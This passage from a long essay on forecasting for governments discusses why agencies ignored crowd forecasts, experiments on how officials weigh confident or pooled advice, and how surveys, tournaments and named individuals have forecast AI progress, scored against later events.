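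| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts lacked time, and there was no phone app |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People discount a method whose workings they cannot see |

The interviewees thought the crowd's forecasts needed a powerful supporter. Several said analysts would have supplied the forecasts if one senior official had demanded to see them. This would explain why interviewees so often mentioned bureaucratic politics and lack of interest together, because an analyst has no reason to cite a forecast that no reader wants.

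The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers mainly asked interviewees how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, then inferred from the advice what had gone wrong. They counted an answer under an explanation if any one of them saw a connection. The low figure for transparency depends partly on how they sorted the answers. One interviewee complained that officials struggled to interpret probabilities without the reasoning behind them, and the researchers counted that as lack of interest. When they asked everyone what should accompany a crowd forecast, most of the answers were about explaining the method.

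Dominic Cummings had wanted explanations too, but the American platforms gave a percentage and left the official to guess why.

### What reformers proposed, and what Britain built

*Keeping Score*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that the agencies should build a new crowd forecasting platform and record how their forecasts turn out. It blamed the earlier failures on programmes that had no clear user in mind, a product that officials could not see or touch, and the gap between research and operating budgets. It also warned that prediction markets suit secret work badly, because few people are allowed to take part and a market with few traders sets poor prices.

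A sequel by Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, turned the argument into a list:

- State likelihoods as percentages.
- Run one classified platform and one open one, and consider letting allies in.
- Put the platform in a central office, such as that of the Director of National Intelligence.
- Collect probabilities directly, because a market rewards good timing as well as accuracy.
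- Explain who made each forecast and why the question matters.
- Write the use of forecasts into the rules for analysts.

Since 2015 those rules have tied phrases to ranges of probability, but "likely" covers everything from 55% to 80%. An official might reasonably wait at 55% and act at 80%.

The two Pennsylvania studies should not count as independent evidence. Horowitz co-wrote both, each reports 25 interviews, and one interviewee's remark about allies appears almost word for word in both. Many of the people in Samotin and colleagues' study came from earlier forecasting projects, so they were probably friendlier to forecasting than most officials.

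Ciocca and colleagues took Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, which started in 2020, as their model. By April 2021, 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it, and by November the total was 19,000. The platform collects probabilities directly, uses open information, and ranks people by accuracy, with the ranking as the only reward. Ciocca and colleagues call the results amazing, but they give figures only for participation, with no accuracy scores or examples of a decision that changed. The American market had also attracted thousands of forecasters before it closed.

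In 2022 and 2023 Czech Priorities, a Prague think tank, ran a smaller pilot in which ministries and other public bodies submitted questions they were already working on and a pool of forecasters answered them. This addressed the American complaint that questions on forecasting platforms were chosen because they were easy to measure. It also limited the pilot to questions that would be resolved soon enough to matter to the public bodies.

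In the United States, the National Intelligence Council announced a new forecasting effort in 2021. Its public platform, INFER, opened in February 2022 with questions on AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and climate change. Ciocca and colleagues asked interviewees how likely the government was to adopt a crowd-forecasting platform within five to ten years, and the average answer was 74%. The question did not define "adopt", so a tournament could not have used it. INFER might already count as adoption, and so might the earlier market, which had 4,300 users but almost no readers.

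### Machines in the Metaculus Cup

In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines on the forecasting site Metaculus. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) treats as a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in spring 2025.

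Metaculus usually computes such points as 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between two forecasters' probabilities for what actually happened. A 20-point lead is like giving the true outcome 61% when the other forecaster gave it 50%, and a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.1%.

The Good Judgment Project needed thousands of volunteers and a year of results before it could name its first superforecasters. A ministry can now put a question to ten bots and have their answers, with written reasons, the same day. It can ask for forecasts of what will happen if a programme is funded and if it isn't, and repeat the exercise daily. Bots can also run on a closed network without a clearance, which removes the shortage of traders that weakened the classified market.

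Ten bots do not bring ten independent opinions, however. If *n* equally accurate forecasters make errors that all correlate with one another at a level *r*, their average is only as good as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to 2.7. With a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for models that learned from much the same text, it comes to 1.2. Aitchison and colleagues' finding that strong models often duplicate one another points the same way. A few people who think differently may therefore add more to a pool of bots than another ten bots would.

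The contests also settle within months, so a tie in one is only indirect evidence about forecasts of a fusion plant or a missile shield 15 years away. Forecasts about AI itself have a longer scored record. Someone still has to write questions that an official cares about and wait for them to close, which now accounts for most of the cost.

Cost was not the interviewees' main complaint, though. An agency with cheap forecasts may still lack an office whose job is to use them, or a senior reader who asks for them. Cheap forecasts may also make analysts more afraid of being scored, because an agency could now compare every analyst's record with a bot's.

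## Experiments on how people and officials weigh advice

The officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed could only give their opinions on why agencies ignored pooled forecasts. Psychologists and economists have run experiments that vary one feature of a piece of advice and record how closely people follow it. Most of their subjects were students, but a few studies have tested military officers, mayors and officials who run public programmes.

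### Sounding sure

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. The advisers estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise, and they got the direction right equally often. One was fairly well calibrated and the other overconfident. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks, and two-thirds of the students would have preferred to hire the overconfident one. Students also tended to think this adviser knew more and had been right more often.

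Suppose that each adviser called 17 of the 24 stocks correctly, one always at 70% and the other always at 95%. Their Brier scores would be

(17 × 0.3² + 7 × 0.7²) / 24 = 0.207 and (17 × 0.05² + 7 × 0.95²) / 24 = 0.265

With these figures, most of the students would have hired an adviser who did worse than a constant 50%.

Other researchers had found that confident people lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that this depended on how easily people could check the advice. They asked participants, over 90% of them students, to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen full-body pictures, then gave an estimate, and participants could revise their own. The confident adviser was about 95% sure on average, and the hesitant one about 30% sure.

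In one experiment, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. On a five-point credibility scale, they rated a confident adviser 4.0 when right and 2.2 when wrong. A hesitant adviser who was wrong got 2.8, so errors damaged credibility more when the adviser was confident.

Another 377 people took part in an experiment that varied the feedback. The table shows how far they moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

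| What participants could learn about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The result each time, free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Nothing | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| The result, if they gave up a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The gap in the top row could easily be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. When participants had to pay for feedback, they bought it only 22% of the time. Only 35% ever checked the confident adviser, compared with 53% for the hesitant one, so confidence discouraged checks that could have exposed a bad adviser. A minister who hears a forecast about a technology 15 years away is in the same position as the participants in the middle row. Churchill was in much the same position when he read Cherwell's memorandum in 1942.

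Advisers do not have to claim certainty to be persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated an adviser's manner from the content of the advice in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who were not officials. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably". In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that adding a confidence interval (a range that probably contains the true value) to an estimate usually made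 people at least as likely to follow it.

So an adviser could probably tell a minister that she has studied a rocket closely and gives it a 30% chance of flying within five years, and lose nothing by it. The photograph experiments support Tetlock's explanation, in Harvard Kennedy School's report, that eminent forecasters avoid numbers because they fear losing status. People in the experiments punished confident advisers only when they could see the errors, so an adviser who sounds sure but says nothing precise enough to check benefits from confidence with little risk.

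Not everyone prefers confident advisers. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, but high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed predictable. Participants also judged advisers to be more expert when their confidence varied between forecasts. This cue is sensible because a forecaster who gives every project the same probability doesn't distinguish likely successes from likely failures.

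### Why people pass over the average

Officials who have several forecasts can average them, but many people doubt that averaging improves accuracy. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that many students thought the average of two people's estimates would be only as accurate as a typical estimate from one of them. The students seem to have reasoned that mixing a good judge with a bad one gives a mediocre result.

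Suppose two engineers forecast that a rocket will take 20 and 40 months, an average of 30. If it takes 25, the engineers miss by 5 and 15 months, or 10 on average, while the average forecast misses by 5. If it takes 50, they miss by 30 and 10, or 20 on average, and the average forecast also misses by 20. Measured in months, the error of the average forecast equals the judges' average error when both are wrong in the same direction, and is smaller when the truth lies between their forecasts. The students' mistake became less common when they could see how often two estimates fell on either side of the truth.

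People who believe that averaging produces mediocrity have good reason to look for the one best expert. Albert Mannes, Soll and Larrick proposed a compromise in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014): rank judges by some sign of ability, such as recent accuracy, and average only the top five. In simulations and 90 existing sets of estimates, this method was accurate across a wider range of conditions than either the whole crowd's average or a single judge. In their experiments, people disliked whole-crowd averages and were drawn to experts, but were willing to use the average of a small, select group.

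A minister could easily adopt this approach, since five people can meet and answer questions. But ranking advisers requires some evidence of ability. For a fusion plant or a missile shield, nobody has a record of several recent forecasts, and choosing five advisers by reputation would bring back the problem of judging advisers by fame.

### When a famous success is a bad sign

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly forecasting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments and from professional economists' forecasts in a *Wall Street Journal* survey between 2002 and 2005. They counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall, and the one with the most correct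 extreme calls had the worst overall record.

The cause is selection, as with Tetlock's hedgehogs. In a hypothetical example, 100 advisers are asked whether each of many technologies will have a breakthrough within five years, and one in ten does. Eighty of the advisers are careful and forecast a breakthrough only when they have strong evidence. The other 20 are bold and forecast one 60% of the time, whatever the evidence.

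| | Careful advisers | Bold advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 80 | 20 |
| Share of breakthroughs they forecast | 10% | 60% |
| Share of non-events they wrongly call breakthroughs | About 1% | 60% |
| Share of all their forecasts that are right | 90% | 42% |
| Expected number who call one given breakthrough | 8 | 12 |
| Expected number who call two given breakthroughs | 0.8 | 7.2 |

An official who hires one of the 100 forecasters at random can expect an adviser who is right 80% of the time. If she hires at random from the 20 who correctly predicted a famous breakthrough, that falls to 61%, and among those who predicted two it falls to 47%. Accuracy is lower among those with two successes because she is choosing forecasters by their successes without counting the false alarms in between.

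The result depends on how hard the breakthrough was to foresee. If careful advisers had predicted 80% of breakthroughs instead of 10%, 64 of the 76 people who predicted one would have been careful. Denrell and Fang's argument is therefore strongest for events that almost nobody could have predicted from evidence. The light hydrogen warhead of 1953 was probably different, because someone who understood bomb physics had grounds to forecast it.

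### How overconfident officials are

Officials also weigh advice against their own forecasts. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four institutions for senior officials, including the US National War College. Each person was given 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true. Most of the statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

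When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. When they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. They could tell true statements from false ones to some extent, but their estimates differed by 80 percentage points when the actual rates differed by only 25. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.28, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

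The officials were about as overconfident as 775 online respondents who took one of the same surveys, and more overconfident than the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project. When those volunteers gave an event a 95% chance, it happened about 85% of the time.

Friedman also found that officials tend to overestimate the chance that the statement they are asked about is true. He asked half of them the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 such questions, the two average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. If an official asks only whether a rival's missile programme will succeed, the wording alone will probably raise the estimate a little. The organisers of a pool can correct for this by asking half its members the opposite question. If one half puts the chance of success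 at 60% and the other puts the chance of failure at 50%, which implies a 50% chance of success, the corrected estimate is the average, 55%.

A random subset of officials spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups before taking the survey. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest, and nearly all of the improvement came from extra caution. That is a good result for two minutes of reading, but the trained officials still did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. Each took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

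Friedman advises officials to treat "likely" as closer to 60% than 90%, and to apply the same discount to other people's advice. His survey evidence supports this for quick judgments but does not show that finished assessments need the same discount. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts on the Middle East and found them underconfident, so discounting them further would have made them worse. Some psychologists, notably Gerd Gigerenzer, have also argued that quizzes exaggerate overconfidence because researchers choose questions with surprising answers. Friedman's forecasting questions are less open to this objection because he wrote them before anyone knew the answers, and officials were even more overconfident on those.

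### Numbers in a rescue mission

Intelligence agencies often justify vague wording by saying that a number would make a guess look scientific and encourage rash decisions. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this claim with 407 officials at two military education programmes and 3,017 people online. In one scenario, ISIS was holding three American aid workers hostage in Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound and that, if they were there, special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive. Others read that the chances were 65% and 80%.

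Across the scenarios, numbers did not make people more willing to act. Online participants became more cautious, as did 199 officials who saw only the hostage case. Those officials' support for the raid averaged 5.3 on a seven-point scale with words and 4.5 with numbers, and they were more willing to wait for further information when given numbers. The other 208 officials, who saw three scenarios, showed no clear difference overall. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious therefore comes mainly from the hostage case, but neither group of officials showed any of the rashness that agencies feared.

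The caution may arise because readers can multiply numbers. The reassuring phrases "likely" and "very likely", written as 0.65 and 0.8, multiply to 0.52, or about an even chance of bringing the hostages home.

When officials made their own estimates on 35 questions about foreign affairs, those who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, because they picked extreme values more often. The gap shrank to 6% when Friedman and colleagues interpreted the phrases using earlier research on what people mean by them. There was no significant gap among the more accurate half of the officials. These results support asking advisers for numbers if they have had some training or have a checked track record.

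### Research results against a local expert

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied how officials react when new evidence contradicts what they expected. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were researchers and staff of aid organisations. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw study results, and then assigned probabilities again.

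Vivalt and Coville compared the changes with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine an old estimate with new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

*k* = variance of old estimate / (variance of old estimate + variance of study result)

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds 6 points. If the study's variance is also 1, *k* is 0.5 and she should move to 4. If the study is less precise, with a variance of 9, *k* is 0.1 and she should move only to 2.4.

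Participants changed their estimates by amounts that were too similar in the two kinds of case, and they responded more to good news than to bad. These biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would give, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. Officials, aid staff and researchers did not differ significantly in these biases, but their initial beliefs differed. Officials expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes.

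This weakens one advantage of expert surveys, that they show an official how far the experts disagree. If she pays little attention to ranges, a wide one will not make her much more cautious. Participants responded better to a study's sample size than to an equivalent confidence interval, so changing how uncertainty is reported may help. The study also supports pooling. The officials' best guesses, taken together, were spread about as widely as the results of 36 real studies, yet each official was too sure of her own guess. Pooling their guesses would have given a more realistic picture of the uncertainty than the typical official had.

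In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked 172 officials and aid staff to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical programmes. Each programme came with results from a study, and some also had a local expert's recommendation. According to World Bank slides on the work, the officials either gave technical support or had the power to decide. They would accept a programme with an effect on enrolment 5.4 points smaller if a local expert recommended it. That is more than the 5.1-point median effect of 36 real cash-transfer programmes.

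The figure is imprecise, with a 95% range from about −0.5 to 11.3, and the choices had no consequences. Aid staff would give up only 2.9 points. The officials treated the recommendation as worth a whole programme's effect, although participants knew nothing about the expert's past accuracy. Following a local expert can be reasonable, since one may know things that a study misses. The officials valued a study from their own country at 6.4 points, at least as much as the recommendation. Nakajima (2021) found a similar preference for local studies among American state and local education officials, who did not favour experiments over weaker kinds of study.

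Officials do sometimes act on research. In experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021) found that mayors would pay to learn the results of studies and changed their beliefs after learning them. Telling mayors that reminder letters increase tax payments made their municipalities about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. A mayor could send the letters cheaply and within months, but governments can seldom act that cheaply or quickly on a new weapon or research field.

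### Advice outside the laboratory

In most of these experiments, the adviser was a stranger who gave a few estimates. Churchill had known Cherwell for two decades by 1942, and Arnold and von Kármán were friends for about ten years. An official who has worked with an adviser that long has evidence that no experimenter supplies, such as whether the adviser admits mistakes and whether his small warnings come true. But the official may have seen him be right about a different subject, as Congress's leaders had seen Bush be right about the atomic bomb. Long acquaintance also helps little if nobody records the forecasts, because people remember the correct ones.

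Participants in an experiment also do not have to answer for a wrong decision. An official who followed a famous scientist's advice can name him at the inquiry, but one who relied on the average of 200 forecasts has no individual to name. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong suggested in 1980 that people sometimes pay for expert advice more to avoid responsibility than to get accurate forecasts. Fear of blame can also favour a group, because a report signed by fifteen people protects the official and spreads the blame among them.

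Advice in these studies was usually a number or a recommendation, and participants could not ask what it depended on or what would change it. Governments also need someone to make the decision and carry it out. At the 2026 conference where Tetlock spoke, Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, said she wanted predictions to take her up to the point of decision, followed by "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility." Trevor Gardner's work on the Atlas missile involved this kind of judgment and responsibility, which a Brier score would not measure.

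## Individual and pooled forecasts of AI progress, scored against events

Michie's 1973 poll of AI specialists could not be fully scored for 50 years. People have made many dated forecasts about AI since 2016, and enough of those dates have passed to compare pooled forecasts with those of named individuals. Pooled forecasts mostly underestimated how quickly AI would gain abilities, while famous individuals erred in both directions.

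### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Each respondent estimates when machines will reach a milestone by giving three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2100. The organisers fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement, so the published date depends partly on the organisers' choices.

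The surveys' main question is when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys.

The 2023 respondents also forecast that all jobs would be automated by 2116, 69 years after they expected machines to be able to do every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, attributes the gap to the time firms need to adopt new technology. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. Sarma and colleagues note that rephrasing a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

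Nearer milestones are easier to check. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write high-school essays better than people by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the survey's 32 milestones with events up to early 2023 and found, at first look, that the experts had the overall pace "just right". At that point AI still could not fold laundry or win at Angry Birds.

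The researchers did much worse on mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and specialists. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that came true.

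| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row counts as one yes/no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Both groups did poorly on these four questions because AI progressed quickly on all of them. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

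Two individuals had bet on nearly the same olympiad question a few months earlier. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone, gave it at least 16%. Yudkowsky did best of the four, but his Brier score was still about 0.7, where 0 is perfect. One event cannot show that he forecasts better than a panel, and all four would have told an official who asked that gold was unlikely.

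The tournament's participants were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A government therefore could not have corrected the pooled forecasts by assuming that they always underestimate technological progress.

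On average, individual participants were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which made the pooled forecast slightly more accurate than the no-change rule but not more accurate than the trend rule.

### LEAP

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions roughly every month. The panel had 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which covers the first three rounds, reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers.

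One question was whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 or 2040. The median expert gave it a 60% chance by 2040. It happened within about a year, which gives that forecast a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But the score does not reflect timing, and an expert who says 60% by 2040 probably expects the event in the 2030s.

After Navier–Stokes was solved, LEAP asked whether another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Superforecasters said 10%. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread out. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and several independent checkers confirmed the proof the next day. Terence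 Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Prediction markets had also given it low odds, so the individual expert and both kinds of pool were wrong.

The panel's dates for broader milestones are still far off. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April–May 2026 round on artificial general intelligence (AGI). LEAP defined this as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do,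 the experts' median date was 2050, compared with 2047 for superforecasters. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Headlines that reduce this to "experts say 2050" drop the condition. Multiplying the median answers gives a rough overall chance:

0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039, 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065

On those figures, the chance of AGI doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s. But a minister who cares about risk should probably also consider the one-in-five chance that it arrives within 13 years.

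The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this kind of question before. Its first LEAP report described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that each one matched events best. The report presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, but the two can differ. A panellist who was certain of moderate progress but expected a quarter of colleagues to disagree would answer 75% for that scenario, not 100%. The institute changed the text after an outside critic pointed this out, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

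### Hinton, the laboratory heads and the sceptics

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Ten years have now passed, and hospitals use AI to help read scans but still train and hire radiologists. Hinton was thinking about reading images, and radiologists do many other tasks. A health ministry that had followed his advice would now have too few radiologists.

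AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, grades this as a miss. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only one came true: an olympiad gold medal by 2025. The others it marked as misses were these:

- Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
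- Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, thought AI agents might join the workforce in 2025.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) judges the company leaders less harshly than the Ledger does. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that what the leaders promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. He and the Ledger largely agree on the facts, but the Ledger selects the most prominent claims and counts any late one as a failure, while Todd measures how late they were. A year's delay would ruin an investor's bet on Amodei's claim but matter little to a government whose new law will take three years to pass. Todd, a member of LEAP who had argued that AGI would arrive early, also had a stake in the result, though he scored his own forecasts as mostly too slow.

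Graders disagree more seriously when claims are vague. The Ledger counts Altman's prediction about agents as a miss, but others judged a similar description of 2025 fairly accurate because coding agents were already earning hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody had specified how many agents would join or what "join" meant.

Sceptics have a mixed record too. At the start of 2025 Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for his criticism of AI companies, contradicted Musk and correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive that year. In July 2025 he called a forecast by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, of a leap in AI mathematics "pure fantasy". Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the leap, and Todd credits him with being right.

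Other doubters changed their minds in public. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that this was probably true then but that the models are close now. By then he was working with a company that builds AI forecasters, so his interests had changed as well as the evidence.

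### Kokotajlo's essay and "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo has the most closely examined record of any individual AI forecaster. In 2021, before joining OpenAI, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* over a weekend. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews its claims. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, then agents. He also correctly predicted that AI assistants would be in wide use by 2026 and that companies would shape what chatbots say about their feelings.

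His political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological camps, and chatbots that change people's political views. He has since said he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion. Nardo argues that anyone willing to take a steady trend seriously could forecast capabilities, but that politics has no such trend to extend. Hinton's forecast about radiologists fits the same pattern, since he knew more about neural networks than about hospitals.

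In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a more detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The title does not make clear that 2027 was their most likely single year rather than their median, which they explained in a note added in November 2025. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come after 2029.

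Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, comparing its predictions with events one quantity at a time. They estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed a year after publication would arrive after 12 / 0.65, or about 18 months. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

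The 65% depends on the averaging method. Taking each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by type, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The main estimate uses the grouped method, although its result is less favorable. By July 2026, new data had raised that estimate to about 75%.

They have also changed their dates several times:

| When | What they said |
|---|---|
| During 2025 | Several of them moved their AGI dates later |
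| February 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029; Lifland's was the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again |
| November 2026 | An AI that makes human researchers unnecessary to a laboratory will probably arrive in 2027 |

The last change came from an estimate by METR, a group that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up of that size less than a 4% chance. The Good Judgment Project found that good forecasters update often. But the swing also shows how much one new measurement can move the dates, and METR's range for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3 times.

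### The scores side by side

The table gives the main forecasts with a date, a number or both.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Odds or expected date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI writes high-school essays better than people | Even odds by 2026 | Passable essays by late 2022 |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI better than radiologists | 5 years, perhaps 10 | Better at some image tasks only |
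| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Wide use of AI assistants | 2026 | Happened |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Surge in AI propaganda | Mid-2020s | Smaller than he expected |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Happened, July 2025 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | Happened, July 2025 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Price of green hydrogen in 2024 | $4.50 per kilogram | $7.50 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium ones | About 2054 | September 2026 |
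| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Did not happen |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Late |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Largest AI company's annual revenue rate | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | China centralises its AI laboratories | Mid-2026 | Did not happen |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI helps solve a Millennium problem by 2040 | 60% | September 2026 |
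| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | One more Millennium problem by year-end | 10% | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |

### Why the pools ran slow

METR's best-known measure shows one mechanism clearly. It gives the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. When LEAP asked about it on 20 April 2026, the best figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That growth over 8.4 months requires

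log₂(3.4 / 1.5) = 1.18 doublings, or one doubling every 7.1 months

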